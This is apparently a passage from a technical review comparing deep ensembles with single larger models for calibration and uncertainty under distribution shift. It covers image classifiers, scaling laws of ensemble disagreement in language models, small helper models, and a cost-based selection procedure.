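To look for hidden ensembles, Kirsch took one network from the widest MNIST ensemble and searched for ten different subsets of its weights that could each classify digits. These sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This fits with implicit ensembling, but Kirsch notes that it doesn't prove that averaging inside wide networks causes the fall in disagreement. The search also rewarded sub-networks for being different, so some of their disagreement may come from the search. The original network's entropy was better at detecting images of clothing than the entropy of the ten sub-networks' average prediction.

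More training data can reduce disagreement too. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fitted power laws to several measures of uncertainty, mostly for image classifiers trained on increasingly large subsets of a dataset. Epistemic uncertainty usually fell as a power of the amount of data. They report similar behaviour on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but they varied the amount of training data in that test, not model size.

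The effect of model size on epistemic uncertainty was mixed. In ResNets with 12 to 60 million parameters, uncertainty was roughly flat when measured with dropout, which randomly switches off units to produce varied predictions. It rose with size when measured with IVON, a training method that learns a range of plausible values for each weight. In vision transformers, measured with dropout, it fell with size, but with exponents smaller than 0.2, so ten times as many parameters would reduce it by at most 37%. Both methods get varied predictions from a single trained network, so these results may not apply to ensembles of separately trained networks.

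### The dispute of 2020 to 2022

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov compared one wide network with several thinner ones in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020). On CIFAR-100, a single WideResNet-28-10 convolutional network scored 80.6% accuracy, and an ensemble of sixteen thinner networks with the same total number of parameters scored 82.52%. Thinning a convolutional network reduces its FLOPs about as much as its parameters, so the two options also needed similar amounts of computation. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so these results don't measure accuracy under distribution shift.

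Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensembles have any advantage under distribution shift that a larger single network can't match. They built ensembles of four networks and plotted their performance on ordinary and shifted images, using the 137 CIFAR-10 models from Miller and colleagues' study for comparison. The ensembles did better than their members under shift, but they had no effective robustness, meaning no advantage over single networks with similar performance on ordinary images. This held for accuracy, NLL, the Brier score and a squared version of calibration error.

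In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newer test set. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 across the ordinary images and 0.76 across the newer ones.

Abe and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but the members were individually less certain there too. Among images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on ordinary and shifted data. For these classifiers, disagreement therefore gave little evidence of shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

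None of this contradicts the CIFAR-100 result, because Abe and colleagues matched the ensemble and the wider network by performance. They leave open which is better for a given number of parameters or FLOPs. Tran and colleagues' Plex study came closer to an equal-compute test, and there a single model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones that each used about a quarter of its compute. The amount of data could explain why the larger model won there and lost on CIFAR-100. Plex's models were pretrained on huge datasets, whereas CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, and a wider network may gain little from training repeatedly on so few.

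### Error that disagreement reveals and error that it misses

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on language models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They made 72 comparisons between publicly available models, mostly pairs and triples, and also trained small models that predict text one character at a time. Some of the public ensembles combine models that differ only in their random seeds, while others combine similar models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of about the same size. They tested the public models on web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data.

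Their analysis divides a model's loss into parts. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can know exactly which word comes next. The rest is reducible loss. Averaging several models' predictions removes some of it, and the amount removed is called the spread:

spread = average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble.

The spread is the part of the reducible loss that shows up as disagreement among the ensemble's members. If the members all give the same predictions, averaging changes nothing and the spread is zero. The reducible loss that remains after averaging comes from errors the members share, so it can't be measured from their disagreement. Members may share errors because they are all too small to represent some pattern in language, or because they all learned from the same incomplete data.

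The largest character-level models, with 170 million parameters, had an average loss of 0.764 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Combining two of them lowered the loss to 0.753, a spread of about 0.0115. With an estimated irreducible loss of 0.411, the average model had a reducible loss of 0.353, so the spread was only about 3% of the reducible loss.

Each model added to an ensemble helps less than the one before. In theory, S models give about 1 − 1/S of the spread that an unlimited number would give, which is half for a pair and two-thirds for a triple. The measured spread of the triple was 1.33 times that of the pair, as predicted. Even an unlimited number of these character-level models would therefore reveal only about 7% of the reducible loss.

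(Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly average the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. The spread then depends only on how much the predictions differ, and not on which token actually comes next. Averaging the probabilities gave similar trends.)

#### How both parts change with size

The spread fell with parameter count N roughly as N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part fell faster, with γ between 0.17 and 0.33. The last column extrapolates both trends to a trillion parameters and gives a range to cover different estimates of the irreducible loss. DataDecide is a suite of models built for comparing training datasets, here C4 and Dolma. Delphi is another open model family.

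| Family | Exponent of the spread | Exponent of the invisible part | Visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

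(For Pythia, the paper gives a spread exponent of 0.138 in one place and 0.200 in others.)

With ten times as many parameters, disagreement among the members falls by 17% to 37%, and the part of the reducible loss that disagreement doesn't reveal falls by 32% to 53%. Kirsch also found that disagreement shrinks, but the members' errors shrink faster, so disagreement reveals a growing share of the remaining reducible loss. Most of that loss would still be hidden at a trillion parameters, so agreement among several large models of the same kind is weak evidence that they are right.

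Differences in the amount of training data probably don't explain the fall in spread. The Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens, yet their spread still fell with size. Once the character-level models had been trained on about 25 bytes of text per parameter, more data changed their spread little. In Rosso and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, more data usually meant less disagreement.

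Disagreement was also useful for finding the places in a text where a model was ignorant. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions in their place. They then tested how well the spread and a single model's entropy predicted the smaller models' error at each point. These are the shares of the variation that each measure explained, for the largest models tested in each family:

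| Family | Spread | One model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 35% | 27% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen | 54% | 10% |
| Delphi | 35% | 12% |

This looks more favourable to disagreement than Abe and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that text is much more ambiguous than photographs. Dozens of words could reasonably follow "She bought a", so even a perfect model would have high entropy there. Disagreement between models filters out this kind of uncertainty. For the character-level models, though, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

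### When several models beat one

An ensemble has a lower loss than a larger model if its spread is bigger than the improvement that the same budget would buy in one model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider two ways to match the budgets of S models with N parameters each, all trained on D tokens:

- **Equal parameters and data.** The single model has S × N parameters and trains on the same D tokens. For dense models, this also roughly matches the compute needed for training and for use.
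- **Equal training compute.** The single model has √S × N parameters and trains on √S × D tokens, the best division of the budget under the Chinchilla scaling law if size and data matter equally.

For example, two 1-billion-parameter models could each train on 20 billion tokens. A single model to compare them with would have 2 billion parameters and train on 20 billion tokens if total parameters are matched, or have 1.4 billion parameters and train on 28 billion tokens if training compute is matched.

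Suppose that the size-dependent part of a model's loss is a × N^(−α), and that an unlimited ensemble would have a spread of c × N^(−γ). With equal parameters and data, the ensemble wins if

c(1 − 1/S) × N^(−γ) > a(1 − S^(−α)) × N^(−α).

The left side is the gain from averaging S models, and the right side is the gain from making one model S times as large. If α is larger than γ, the right side shrinks faster as N grows, so the ensemble must eventually win. The crossover is at

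N* = [a(1 − S^(−α)) / (c(1 − 1/S))]^(1/(α − γ)).

For equal training compute, the larger model also gains from extra data, so 2a(1 − S^(−α/2)) replaces a(1 − S^(−α)) and the crossover comes later.

With α = 0.25, doubling a model's size removes 16% of its size-dependent loss. A pair of models captures half of the unlimited ensemble's spread, so it beats the doubled model only if that spread is more than about 32% of the size-dependent loss. As a rough comparison, only the Qwen pairs have an estimated visible share above 32% at a trillion parameters, so it isn't surprising that ensembles of much smaller models usually do worse than one large model.

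#### Measured results

Most of the ensembles did lose to the larger model on ordinary text, although the gap generally narrowed with size. The character-level models show this most directly, because they all trained on the same amount of text:

| Three models | Total parameters | Loss of the ensemble | One model | Loss of the single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million each | 19 million | 0.918 | 21 million | 0.859 |
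| 50.7 million each | 152 million | 0.795 | 170 million | 0.764 |

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the losses of the 50.7-million-parameter models by interpolating between two training lengths. The single models have about 10% more parameters in total, but that can't account for their lead, because a single 50.7-million-parameter model has a lower loss (0.813) than three 21.4-million-parameter models (0.839), which have 64 million parameters together.

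Ensembling did better with a pair of DataDecide models, each with 371 million parameters and trained on 29.5 billion tokens. Together they beat a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data by 0.0056 nats per byte (95% interval 0.0035 to 0.0077). However, they tied with a 598-million-parameter model trained on 36.7 billion tokens with almost the same compute, so the ensemble's advantage disappeared when part of the single model's budget went to data instead of parameters.

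All of these DataDecide models were intermediate checkpoints at different stages of their learning-rate schedules, so the pair may have won partly because the larger model was at a less favourable stage.

#### Specialised text

Many ensembles beat same-budget single models on music notation, chemical formulas written as strings, chess games and computer-checkable proofs. The spread was often several times higher on these texts than on ordinary web text. These results are the study's closest test of distribution shift, and they suggest that ensembling becomes more competitive on unfamiliar material.

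These results are still limited evidence about distribution shift. Some of the models had probably seen text of these kinds in training, and the Qwen comparison matched only parameter count, not training compute. The score is also a loss, so the results don't show whether accuracy or calibration improved. A direct test would train an ensemble and a larger model with the same recipe, then measure the accuracy and calibration of both on shifted data.

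#### The effect of the estimated floor

Predictions about larger models depend heavily on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss achieved by any model they tested, since the irreducible loss can't be higher than that.

Suppose that doubling a model's size reduces its loss from 0.44 to 0.40. If the floor is 0.26, the reducible loss falls from 0.18 to 0.14, or by 22%. If the floor is 0.33, it falls from 0.11 to 0.07, or by 36%. With the higher floor, larger models are closer to their limit and have less to gain from size, so ensembles should overtake them sooner.

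Over the estimated range of floors, the crossover for pairs of Pythia models with equal parameters and data lies between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters per model. For DataDecide models trained on C4, with equal training compute, it lies between 20 billion and 750 billion. The ranges are wide partly because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/(α − γ). If α exceeds γ by 0.1, a 10% error in the ratio changes the crossover by a factor of 2.6. The ranges leave out other uncertainties, such as whether the power laws hold for much larger models.

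The finding that disagreement reveals a growing share of the error also depends on the floor. If the floor were zero, the trend would reverse for all four groups of public models. The measured spread, its exponents, and the direct comparisons between ensembles and single models don't depend on the floor.

### Ensembles that share their training

A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. This saves compute but makes the copies more alike. In experiments with the character-level models, the share of the spread lost was about

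0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

For a pair, this gives:

| Shared fraction of training | Training compute saved | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the latest copies in the experiment branched off after 62.5% of training. Each model size also had only one original and one copy per branching point, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the loss of spread is much larger than the saving in every row.

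LoRA makes ensemble members even more alike. It leaves a pretrained model's weights fixed and trains only a small set of additional ones, so several LoRA versions can share one copy of the original weights and need little extra storage. In the same experiments, pairs of LoRA versions had between a quarter and a half of the spread of fully trained copies that branched off at the same late point. Agreement among LoRA versions is very weak evidence that the original model was right.

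Rewarding the copies for disagreeing didn't solve the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added this reward when training late copies, and the spread grew to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level. But the members' own predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread.

### Adding a small helper to a large model

An ensemble's members don't have to be the same size. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, paired Qwen2-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, with Qwen2-1.5B. They fine-tuned both on multiple-choice questions with LoRA and combined their logits:

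combined logit = α × (large model's logit) + β × (small model's logit).

The weights α and β, which are unrelated to the exponents above, were chosen to minimise NLL on separate labelled examples. They don't have to add up to 1, so fitting them also performs temperature scaling. If β is zero, the method is exactly temperature scaling of the large model.

On CommonsenseQA (CSQA), a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the average fitted weights were α = 0.120 for the large model and β = 0.071 for the small one. Suppose that on two different questions, the large model's logit for option A is 22 higher than its logit for option B, which without scaling would mean almost complete confidence in A. If the small model's logit for A is 16 higher than for B on the first question, the combined gap is 3.8 and the confidence in A is 98%. If its logit for A is 16 lower on the second question, the combined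 gap is 1.5 and the answer is still A, but with 82% confidence. Temperature scaling of the large model alone would give both questions the same confidence.

These are the main results on CSQA, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Compute per question | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 1 | 85.3% | 14.38% | 2.557 |
| Large model with temperature scaling | about 1 | 85.3% | 3.54% | 0.525 |
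| Large and small models | 1.22 | 85.7% | 2.81% | 0.473 |
| Two large models, averaged | 2 | 85.8% | 10.35% | 1.925 |
| BLoB, which averages ten sampled versions of the large model | about 10 | 86.6% | 2.04% | 0.361 |

Temperature scaling alone accounts for 94% of the improvement in ECE from 14.38% to 2.81%. The remaining 0.73 points are within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.89 points for the two methods). The improvement in NLL is clearer. Across four pairings of models and six datasets, adding the small model gave lower NLL than temperature scaling in all 24 cases and lower ECE in 22.

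The pair of large models looks bad in the table, but Akturk and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to it. Both models are very overconfident, and averaging them corrects only some of that. They are also LoRA versions of the same pretrained model, so they probably share most of their errors. A fair comparison would fit a temperature for the pair as well.

A small model may help more if it comes from a different family than the large one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the large model, Qwen2-1.5B improved NLL more than Llama-3.2-1B did on all six datasets. This could be because the Qwen model makes different mistakes, but it is also larger and more accurate than Llama-3.2-1B, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

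The study doesn't test distribution shift. For each dataset, Akturk and colleagues fine-tuned the models, fitted the weights and measured the results on separate parts of the same data. Weights fitted on ordinary questions could be wrong under shift, just as a fitted temperature can. The small model might become much less accurate than the large one on unfamiliar questions, and its fixed weight would then be too high. Fitting the weights on ARC-Easy, one of the six datasets, and measuring calibration on the harder ARC-Challenge would test this.

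### A procedure for choosing

It makes sense to start with the cheapest option and spend more only if it isn't good enough:

1. Fit a temperature for the existing single model on ordinary labelled data. Measure its accuracy, NLL and ECE on shifted data.
2. If the results are good enough, stop. If accuracy is fine but calibration isn't, and labelled examples from the new setting are available, fit a new temperature on some of them and measure again on the rest.
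3. If the results are still not good enough, identify the budget that binds, whether memory, latency or training compute, and list the options that fit within it.
4. Fit a temperature for each option separately. For an ensemble, average the predictions first and then fit a temperature for the result.
5. Compare the options on the same shifted examples, with confidence intervals for the differences.

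The order in step 4 matters because averaging calibrated models can produce an underconfident ensemble. A calibrated model's average loss equals its average entropy, and averaging several such models' probabilities lowers the loss and raises the entropy. Members with a loss and entropy of 0.50 nats might form an ensemble with a loss of 0.47 and an entropy of 0.53. If the members are overconfident, the same effect improves calibration, so an ensemble can seem better calibrated than a single model just because nobody rescaled the single model.

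The costs of the main options, relative to one model with N parameters trained on D tokens, are roughly:

| Option | Memory for weights | Compute per input | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, N parameters, with temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same model with a helper a fifth of its size, trained on as much data | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Four models, N parameters each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
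| One model, 4N parameters, D tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One model, 2N parameters, 2D tokens | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When the budget is memory, a single large model is a better first choice for ordinary data than several smaller ones with the same total parameters. An ensemble is worth testing if the shifted data are highly specialised. Storing weights at lower precision allows more combinations to fit. A device with 16 GB could hold the weights of one 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits (14 GB), two 3-billion-parameter models at 16 bits (12 GB), or a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits with a 1.5-billion-parameter helper at 16 bits (10 GB). If speed doesn't matter, a classifier can load the members of an ensemble one at a time, so it needs memory for only one at a time.

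**Latency.** Members on separate processors can run at the same time, so an ensemble of four may take little longer than one of its members. On a single busy processor, the members' running times add up. A language model ensemble that writes text has to combine its members' predictions before choosing each token, so the slowest member limits the ensemble's speed. The members also need compatible vocabularies, which rules out many combinations of models from different developers.

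The single model in the last row of the table takes the same compute to train as four small models, but needs half the memory and half the inference compute. An ensemble would have to be clearly better under shift to justify the extra memory and compute. The case for an ensemble is stronger when data are scarce. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which ensembles of language models beat larger single models when training reused the same data many times. Ensembling existing models requires no new pretraining, so only memory and latency matter.

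If the purpose is to detect unreliable answers, the comparison should include the AUROC for correctness, computed from disagreement for the ensemble and from confidence for the larger model. It should also include the ensemble's average confidence, since disagreement may add nothing to it, as Abe and colleagues found with image classifiers. A less accurate ensemble could still be the better choice if its disagreement identifies more of the errors on shifted data.
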